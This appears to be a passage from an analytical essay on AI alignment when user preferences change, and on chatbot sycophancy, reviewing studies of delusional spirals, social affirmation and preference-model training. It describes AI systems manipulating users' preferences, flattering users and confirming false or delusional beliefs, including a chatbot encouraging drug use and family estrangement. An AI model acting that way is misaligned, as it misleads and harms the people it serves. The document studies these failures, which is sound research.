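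Lock-in can affect whole populations too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that systems strongly aligned with users' past preferences will become increasingly misaligned as values change through cultural drift, new generations or abrupt changes in conditions.

An AI scored by someone's initial preferences can also have a reason to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man they call Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life. The best policy according to his original ambition is still to get him writing and keep him at it, even though he would score each step at −10 once he was a poet.

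Derek's case is harder than Bob's for a defender of the sufficiency claim. A defender can say that Bob, the conspiracy theorist, holds false beliefs and would want the AI to stop if he were informed. Derek may have no false beliefs. His assistant could warn him that he will be miserable, but he already values poetry above happiness. The informed-desire theory of wellbeing doesn't settle whether he is worse off, because he could know all the facts throughout and still prefer poetry at the start and a different life later.

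### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring an AI when the preferences of the person it serves can change. They also describe Diana, whose AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she won't welcome it then.

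The table shows the best policy for each case under each notion, with Bob starting in his natural state, Derek in his ambitious one and Diana in her tired one. The paper's "ParetoUD" rule requires every version of the person to find the AI at least as good as having no AI.

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
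| Final reward | The person's at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet | Nudge her |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person they would have been at each step without the AI | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI may not alter how they would have developed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
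| Myopic reward | The person's now, counting only the next step | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Privileged reward | That of one evaluative state that someone has chosen as the right one | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | That of every state the person could reach | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each notion either permits undesirable influence or is so risk-averse that the AI can often do nothing useful. Final reward gives an AI the most freedom to manipulate, because it ignores what the person thought before the AI changed them. The usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

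ParetoUD is the most careful of the eight. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every reachable reward function gives it at least as high an expected total as doing nothing. Among these policies, the AI chooses one that no other can improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another. Taylor, for example, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each possible Taylor would prefer their own career, but both would rather have either career than stay stuck, so the AI may encourage either one. For Bob, Derek and Diana, no change is acceptable to every version of the person, so the AI leaves them alone.

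Diana's scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would still say the AI should leave Bob alone but may nudge Diana, though Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her could be paternalistic. If those people are right, no rule that looks only at the scores and transitions can treat both cases correctly. The AI would need to know something about conspiracy theories and exercise that the model leaves out.

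The paper also analyzes an AI that makes a new plan at every step, judging the whole future by the person's current preferences. This is probably the closest match to Christiano's definition. Such an AI leaves Bob alone if he is in his natural state, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one. It makes Derek a poet, then stops encouraging him once he hates being one.

Carroll and colleagues designed these very small examples to show that each notion can fail, so the examples do not indicate how often any notion would fail. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to serve someone who changes.

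### Choices that change the person making them

*Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Having a child is a standard example. A woman who doesn't want children cannot fully know what motherhood would be like for her, and if she has a child, she may judge her choice by preferences motherhood gave her. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul argues that there is no rational basis for making decisions that change the self in this way. If so, making the woman's AI assistant more competent will not help much. It can tell her how thousands of mothers felt, but it cannot work out from that whether her present or future preferences should decide.

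Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, thinks such choices can be rational. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes taking a weighted average of what a person's different selves value. Suppose the woman now scores a childless life at 10 and motherhood at 4, and that as a mother she would score them at 3 and 12. If her future self has weight w and her present self has weight 1 − w, motherhood comes out ahead when

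4(1 − w) + 12w > 10(1 − w) + 3w

that is, when w is above 0.4. Her assistant could ask how much weight she wants to give the person she would become. Her answer would be a higher-order wish, and acting on it would clearly be doing what she wants.

Carroll and colleagues raise two difficulties with Pettigrew's proposal. If people reconsider the weights at every decision, they may start plans they later abandon. And the woman's present score for motherhood may already reflect how much she cares about her future self's happiness, in which case the average counts that happiness twice.

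People sometimes unintentionally adjust their preferences to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls the results "adaptive preferences". Suppose a man asks his assistant to find him a flat in the city centre, but he can't afford one. If the assistant tells him so, he might gradually warm to the suburbs. The assistant could instead say nothing about the prices and send him cheerful articles about suburban life until he no longer wants to live in the centre. He ends up content in the same flat either way, so his final preferences don't show which of these the assistant did.

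An assistant trained to satisfy his future preferences has a reason to send the articles, because it scores higher when his preferences are easier to satisfy. An intent-aligned assistant would not deliberately change his preferences this way if it knew he would object, but it might change them unintentionally.

### Values that change by accident

Some people on alignment forums have worried that well-meaning AIs could corrupt human values by accident, an idea that apparently goes back to Wei Dai. People's values developed under ordinary conditions. An AI that quickly gives them new powers, choices and arguments may put them in situations where those values become a poor guide or change for the worse. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to arrange her life so that she rarely has to wait, argue or compromise. It does this very well, and after two years she finds other people intolerable, which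 neither she nor the assistant intended.

Christiano's definition would still count this assistant as aligned, because *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* allows an aligned AI to make "moral or psychological errors". A defender of the sufficiency claim can therefore call the outcome a failure of competence, but the competence required is demanding. The assistant would have to predict how years of its help would change the woman's character, and recognise that change as a loss even if she came to approve of it.

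Carroll and colleagues define influence broadly enough to include such accidents. They count any difference between how a person's evaluative states develop with the AI and how they would have developed if the AI had always done nothing, whatever the AI was aiming at. Some earlier researchers tried to make AI systems unaware that they could change people's preferences. This removes the direct incentive to change preferences, but Derek's case shows that the AI may still change them. Carroll and colleagues' comparison also requires specifying what doing nothing means, which is hard for an assistant that someone has used every day for years.

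An assistant also probably can't avoid influencing people altogether. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) brings together evidence that people form many of their preferences by acting and interacting. After choosing between two things, people tend to like the chosen one more and the other less than they did before, especially if their initial preference was weak. They are also more likely to favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate.

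This is a problem for the competence reply, which relies on the assistant asking before it acts. Someone with no settled view may give inconsistent answers to "Shall I sell the house?" and "Shall I keep the house?" By choosing which question to ask, the assistant may help create the preference it then serves.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

An assistant has to know that a preference has changed before it can decide whether to follow the new one. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people give different answers to the same moral question. They showed participants pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and past violent crimes.

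Participants could join up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over about two weeks. Six of these comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the feature order and patient positions shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, these participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons about 6–20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the comparison involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the more their models differed.

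This gives a rough idea of how much an assistant should infer from a reversal. Suppose a person's answer fails to match their settled view 15% of the time, and there is a 5% chance that their view has really changed since the assistant last asked. If they now give the opposite answer, the chance of a real change is

(0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 23%

A second opposite answer on another day raises this to about 63%, and a third to about 91%, if the errors are independent. Asking again after a few days is therefore an easy way to filter out errors caused by tiredness and inattention.

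It does not filter out manipulation, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would give the same answer every day. A lasting change can also be hard to interpret. Some participants in the study used fewer features in their decisions over time. They may have realised after reflection that only a few things mattered, or become bored. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but stress that choices alone are poor evidence of how and why someone changed.

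The participants were also judging strangers in imaginary cases, over only two weeks. People may be more consistent about their own homes and careers, but their preferences also have much longer to change.

### Which changes are legitimate

Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can pass this test by changing the person who judges it, as with Bob, who is delighted with his new beliefs. Pettigrew suggests a stronger test, which requires the person to approve of the nudge both before and after it. This protects Bob, but it also rules out pushing Diana off the couch, since she objects beforehand. ParetoUD rests on a similar idea and is overcautious for the same reason.

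Kanwal and Tran focus more on how preferences form. They want AI systems to keep people's values developing in ways that are coherent, endorsed on reflection, epistemically grounded, protected against manipulation, and empowering under uncertainty. They do not object to influence itself. Schools deliberately teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

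They also distinguish several layers of preference, from passing wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. This helps explain why Diana's case seems different from Bob's. If she is committed to getting fit, a nudge sets that commitment against a passing want. Showing Bob conspiracy theories serves no deeper aim of his and gives him false beliefs.

The same approach suggests what went wrong in the second story about Alice. If her doctor had told her that her diet was less dangerous than she feared, she might have relaxed and ordered the same food for a good reason. But her assistant calmed her because doing so raised her satisfaction, whether or not her fears were justified.

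But the conditions do not follow from trying to do what the principal wants. Asking whether a person would endorse a change on reflection only works if we know which version of the person should reflect, and Bob may sincerely endorse his new beliefs after thinking them over. Requiring that preferences rest on good evidence would exclude those beliefs, but Bob may not want his AI to apply that standard. A developer who builds it in anyway has added a requirement beyond intent alignment, and must decide how far the AI may go in correcting Bob.

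Alice's assistant could have avoided some of this by asking her, when she gave the first instruction, which later changes of mind it should follow. She might have told it to listen if she had new medical advice, but not if she had merely come to feel better about fast food. Charlie could not have protected himself this way, because the preferences he started with were the ones he needed to question.

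## What happens to users when chatbots affirm their beliefs

The therapy chatbot that encouraged Charlie's existing unhealthy thoughts is an invented example, but real chatbots sometimes do much the same. In early 2025 an accountant with no history of mental illness began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) describe his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* and report that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 like it.

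Such cases cannot show how common the problem is. They also cannot show how much of the harm comes from the chatbots' sycophancy, because people who are already becoming deluded may talk to chatbots more. Researchers have since looked for better evidence in experiments, records of real conversations and mathematical models.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Earlier research mostly tested whether chatbots agree with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studies a broader behavior it calls social sycophancy, which is affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it disagrees with the user's statement but still tells them what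 they probably hoped to hear.

Cheng and colleagues gave three kinds of prompts to 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They used another language model to judge whether each answer explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, and excluded answers that took no side. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models affirmed the user 48% more than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the writer in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, they affirmed the user in 47% of cases.

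The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, because the chart for the advice requests shows each model's distance from a human rate of 39%. An average distance of 48 points would mean that the models took the user's side about 87% of the time. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave 50% overall and 47% on the advice requests.

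Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that affirming someone who asks for advice is not always a mistake. The Reddit posts are stronger evidence because people had already agreed that the writer was wrong, although their verdicts reflect the norms of one online community. The result was similar when paid online workers made the judgments instead.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found much lower rates in its own study of people seeking personal guidance, which started from about 639,000 conversations with different users in March and April 2026. A passage quoted by Willison (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, rising to 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic measured whether Claude would push back, hold its position and keep its praise in proportion. The *Science* study measured something different, so these figures don't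 show that sycophancy has fallen since then. But how sycophantic a chatbot is does depend partly on how its developer trains it. Anthropic reports that after it changed its training data, one version of Claude, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as the version before it.

### What one conversation changes

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how affirmation affects people. The preprint reported only two of them, with 1,604 participants. In the first two, each participant imagined being in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the community. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants thought a person or an AI had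 written it.

In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to affirm the user or to disapprove. Afterwards, participants rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the average was among those who received affirming replies:

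| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, stated author varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects in the live chat were smaller but still clear. After statistical adjustment, the effect on feeling in the right had a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.26, and the effect on willingness to repair had one of −0.75 to −0.22. Neither a machine-like tone nor knowing that an AI had written the reply made people less susceptible. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming one.

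It is less clear that the affirmed users were worse off. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, since nobody checked who had been at fault in the real conflicts and, according to the preprint, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot and no group that received no advice, so the differences they found combine the effects of affirmation and criticism. In the live chat, the average for feeling in the right was about 4.2 after criticism and 5.2 after affirmation. If people who talked to nobody would also have averaged 5.2, affirmation had no effect on that average. Cheng and colleagues suggest that uncritical affirmation may leave users worse off than getting no advice, but their experiments could not test this. They say they left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies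 as approval.

A later study, which shares two authors with the *Science* paper, did use a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 1,099 people to discuss interpersonal conflicts. After one conversation, those with the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that the critical replies account for part of the earlier effect, but how large a part is unclear because blaming someone differs from being unwilling to apologise to them.

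Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made the other missing comparison, with people who used no AI. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to a standard chatbot, a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot.

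The standard chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it moved people's choices *away* from their leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the opposite. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the chatbot were also more accurate than people who did not. The probable explanation is that even flattering answers contained facts and arguments that users had overlooked. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect, but users' choices were still no more polarised than those of people without a chatbot.

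The chatbot therefore probably left most users in this experiment no worse off, although the same information without flattery might have helped them more. The result may not extend to quarrels and delusions, because someone dividing money between investments usually has little at stake, and an argument against their first idea does not threaten their self-respect.

### Distorted beliefs, judgments and actions in real conversations

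Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm outside the laboratory. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025, using software that let them find patterns without reading users' messages. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

Sharma and colleagues asked whether a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is only scrubland (reality distortion), press them into putting economic needs above the forest (value judgment distortion), or draft a public comment for them that does not express their position (action distortion).

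A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or what they did after the conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. They compare it to a doctor's influence over a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and knows more, and so could lead the patient into choices they would not want, but this happens only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers best. Sharma and colleagues counted distortion as *actualized* when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent.

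| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Actualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user trusts only the AI on ethical questions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

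The search for actualized distortion also covered conversations with moderate potential, so the last two columns do not show that most of the severe cases led to harm. A rate of 0.076% is about one conversation in 1,300, or 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The number of people affected would be smaller if some had more than one such conversation. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%).

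When chatbots distorted reality, a user typically brought a suspicion, the AI confirmed it emphatically, and the user returned with a larger one. Chatbots rarely caused the distortion by inventing facts. Some users came to believe that intelligence agencies were watching them and treated ordinary technical faults as evidence. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of their beliefs, and most still held those beliefs when the conversation ended.

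In cases of action distortion, people asked the AI to write messages to partners, former partners and relatives, then sent them. Some regretted it immediately, saying "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The AI had written the messages they asked for, but sending them had often damaged the relationship.

Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. A version of Claude classified the conversations, and on a test set over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a rating one level off can still confuse "moderate" with "severe". If it wrongly counted one harmless conversation in 2,000 as actualized reality distortion, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about the rate reported. Other errors lower the rate. The initial screening lost about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, and the method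 missed anyone who felt regret later without returning to say so. Sharma and colleagues think the actualized rates are probably too low, but warn against treating any of their figures as precise.

The study also could not compare these users with similar people who had no chatbot, and someone who suspects a conspiracy can find encouragement on a web forum too. The messages that users regretted sending are better evidence of harm caused by the AI, because the AI wrote them.

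### What users approve of

User ratings may not help developers prevent chatbots from misleading users. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion.

Ratings were also above average for actualized reality distortion, but well below average for actualized distortion of values or actions. The low ratings are unsurprising, because expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify those cases. A person who has adopted a false belief has no reason to regret it while they still hold it. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect messages that went badly, but users may rate a successful deception as good service.

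The participants in the *Science* experiments showed a similar preference. They rated affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality than critical ones and said they were about 13% more likely to return. They also trusted the source more, and often described a chatbot that repeated their view as "objective" or "fair". People who thought their adviser was more objective were also more influenced by its affirmation.

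Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day may have good reason to choose the chatbot that provides it. But this preference becomes a problem when a developer treats it as evidence that the chatbot's advice is good.

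In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. The standard chatbot already flattered them, so users may like affirmation only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 54 other models and saw no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time, although one might expect such a trend if companies were competing to flatter users.

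The gap between what users approve of and what is good for them matters most when developers train on approval. Developers often use a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer and scores answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference. They had Claude write 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to choose the best from increasingly large samples. The share of chosen answers that were disempowering changed little as the samples grew. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which was enough to avoid making the problem worse on these prompts but did not reduce it.

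### How an ideal reasoner can be misled

One might think that only careless or unwell people would let a chatbot talk them into a false belief. Chandra and colleagues tested this idea with a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and she starts out thinking it equally likely that they are safe or dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

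1. She gives an opinion, chosen at random according to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just given, and makes it up if necessary.
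4. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Suppose the chatbot reports a severe reaction to a vaccine. An impartial chatbot would make such a report with probability 3/5 if vaccines were dangerous and 2/5 if they were safe. The report therefore multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by

(3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5

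A reassuring report divides the odds by 1.5. She started at even odds, so after n more alarming reports than reassuring ones, her odds are 1.5 multiplied by itself n times:

| Alarming reports minus reassuring ones | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 96% |
| 11 | 86.5 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

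Twelve net confirmations take her past 99%, the point at which Chandra and colleagues count a "catastrophic delusional spiral".

The user's opinion determines the evidence she receives, which then strengthens her opinion. This causes the spiral even though the chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything. When she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, an always-sycophantic chatbot has a 60% chance of confirming it in the next round, and when she is 96% sure, the chance is 96%. With an impartial chatbot, the chance stays at 40%, so the evidence keeps moving her back towards the truth.

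Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more frequent when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% of rounds, and they happened in half of the conversations when it was sycophantic in every round. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate that leading models respond sycophantically 50–70% of the time.

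They then tried two remedies. The obvious one is to prevent the chatbot from saying anything false. It can still choose which truth to report, however. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports her is

1 − (3/5)² = 64%

compared with 40% for evidence chosen at random. A chatbot that says only true things can therefore still push her towards a false belief. In the simulations it caused fewer spirals than one that made things up, but 10% sycophancy was again enough to raise the rate significantly.

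The other remedy is to warn her. This user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports, but not how often it is sycophantic, so she estimates that from its replies while she learns about vaccines. She falls into a spiral much less often than a user who hasn't been warned. But when the chatbot is sycophantic in 10–50% of rounds, she still spirals significantly more often than she would with an impartial one. Above that level, the pattern becomes obvious and she stops trusting the chatbot. Combining the two remedies doesn't eliminate spirals either. Selected truths mislead a user who knows about sycophancy more often than false reports do, probably because selection is harder to detect.

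Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That limit applies only to people with no other source of information, because the simulated user cannot ask her doctor or read a newspaper. They also chose the model's parameter values somewhat arbitrarily. The simulations show that a spiral doesn't require bad reasoning, but they can't be used to estimate how many real people will fall into one. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical paper, objects that the model's account of the path into delusion relies on heuristic arguments and case studies and is not rigorous.

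*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler mechanism. If a chatbot keeps supplying examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and the user assumes they are a fair sample of the world, each example raises the user's confidence but provides no evidence about whether the hypothesis is true.

Some evidence suggests that the feedback loop also occurs in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted statistical models to chats in which users had become deluded. A model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted significantly better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and the users did so in 15.3% of theirs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that in 37.5% of messages, chatbots told users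 that they or their ideas had grand significance. These logs come from people whose conversations had already gone wrong, so the percentages can't be applied to ordinary users.

The loop also depends on which chatbot someone uses. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants who rated test conversations noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and reinforced delusions. They said the newer GPT-5 calmed such conversations, although it sometimes corrected and validated the same belief in one sentence.

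### Whether the harm lasts

None of the three studies can show lasting harm. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the participants later made peace with the other person. Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to the next. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user only within the chat. However, some users in the Claude conversations reported losses that are hard to reverse, such as the end of a relationship.

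In a longer trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks. The researchers chose problems in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that affirmation could do harm.

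By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot made friends seem less understanding by comparison, because the difference in satisfaction was largest where the chatbot came closest to making people feel as understood as their friends did.

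The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on people's intellectual humility or on how understood they felt by other people, and its users' emotional wellbeing was no different from that of people who used the other chatbots. The finding of lower social satisfaction needs replication, because it was one of many outcomes and the researchers had registered it in advance only as exploratory.

Three weeks may also be too short for the effects to build up. The trial's chatbot retained nothing from one conversation to the next, whereas many assistants now remember what users have told them. A chatbot with memory could bring up a suspicion its user raised months earlier and confirm it again.

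## Whether affirming a false belief is faithful service or misalignment

A man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are tapping his phone. They aren't, but the chatbot answers that he is right to be suspicious. He gives the answer a thumbs-up and comes back the next evening with more evidence. The chatbot's agreement helps to leave him worse off. Within a month he has stopped speaking to the neighbours and spent $3,000 on security equipment.

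One can call this faithful service, because the man wanted agreement, got it and approved of it. One can also call it misalignment, on the grounds that training on people's approval produced a system that seeks approval instead of what the user wants, or incompetence, because the chatbot failed to see that the belief was false or that the man was in trouble. The case counts against the sufficiency claim only if it is faithful service, because the claim covers only AIs that are both intent aligned and competent.

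| Classification | What the chatbot was trying to do | What would change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful service | Give the man the agreement he wanted | Only a decision to override what he wants |
| Misalignment | Win his approval | Training that rewards something else |
| Incompetence | Help him, with a wrong view of the facts or of his state | Better knowledge or judgment |

### Whether he would still want the answer

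The case for faithful service depends on the man's thumbs-up. But he wants to hear "you are right" because he takes it as a sign that he *is* right, not because he enjoys the words themselves. His wish is conditional on being right, just as the father's wish for a hall on the day he had mistaken for his daughter's wedding was conditional on the wedding being that day.

Now suppose he learns that the chatbot would also have told him he was right if he had written that the neighbours were harmless and his wife was imagining things. If he no longer wants the answer once he knows this, the chatbot gave him something he mistook for what he wanted.

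The reason is that agreement is evidence only if it is more likely when he is right than when he is wrong:

odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of agreement if he is right / chance of agreement if he is wrong)

Say he starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that someone is tapping his phone. With some invented figures, agreement from three different sources should affect him as follows:

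| Source | Agrees if he is right | Agrees if he is wrong | Chance he is right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frank friend | 90% | 20% | 33% |
| A flattering chatbot | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| A chatbot that always agrees | 100% | 100% | 10% |

If he treats the flattering chatbot as a frank friend, one answer more than triples his confidence when it should barely change it.

A chatbot can pass the test even if the belief it affirms is false. It might study the same misleading evidence as the man and honestly agree with him. It would have disagreed if the evidence had been different, so he has reason to want its opinion even when it is wrong.

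Real people do not always react as the argument predicts. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery trusted it less, while others accepted it or even liked it. One said that the chatbot was manipulating people, "just not in a bad way". The accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe and a man who thought he had made a mathematical discovery both eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic, but they kept spiralling.

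That doesn't show that they wanted agreement whether or not it was sincere. A man can suspect that chatbots flatter people and still think that this one means what it tells *him*. The test appeals to an informed preference, namely what he would want if he really took in that the chatbot would have agreed with him whichever opinion he gave. This requires much less idealising than most theories of informed preference, because he has to absorb only one fact, which anyone can check by giving the chatbot the opposite opinion.

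### Comfort, fiction and role play

Some users ask for an answer knowing that the assistant would give it whether or not it was true. A woman about to give a speech tells her assistant, "Say I'll be wonderful." A widower asks for a letter in his late wife's voice. Neither takes the result as evidence of anything, so learning how the assistant produced it would not spoil it for them. Giving them what they asked for is faithful service, and an assistant that corrected the widower would be unkind and wrong about what he wanted.

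It can be hard to tell from a transcript whether someone is playing. Sharma and colleagues found users who called Claude "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions. They do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose such relationships, but they warn that it can do harm when people have not given informed consent. A game can also turn serious, so an assistant that is good at role play has to notice when its user stops playing. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes how ChatGPT assured a mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension. The same assurance would have been harmless in a ghost story she had asked for.

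People who ask an AI only for a warm manner may also get more agreement. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes an April 2026 *Nature* study in which researchers trained five models to sound warmer and friendlier. The models did worse on medical knowledge and endorsed false beliefs more often. Someone who picks a "friendly" setting has not agreed to these errors by asking for a warmer tone.

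### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the model began to flatter users. In the kind of training used for the update, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

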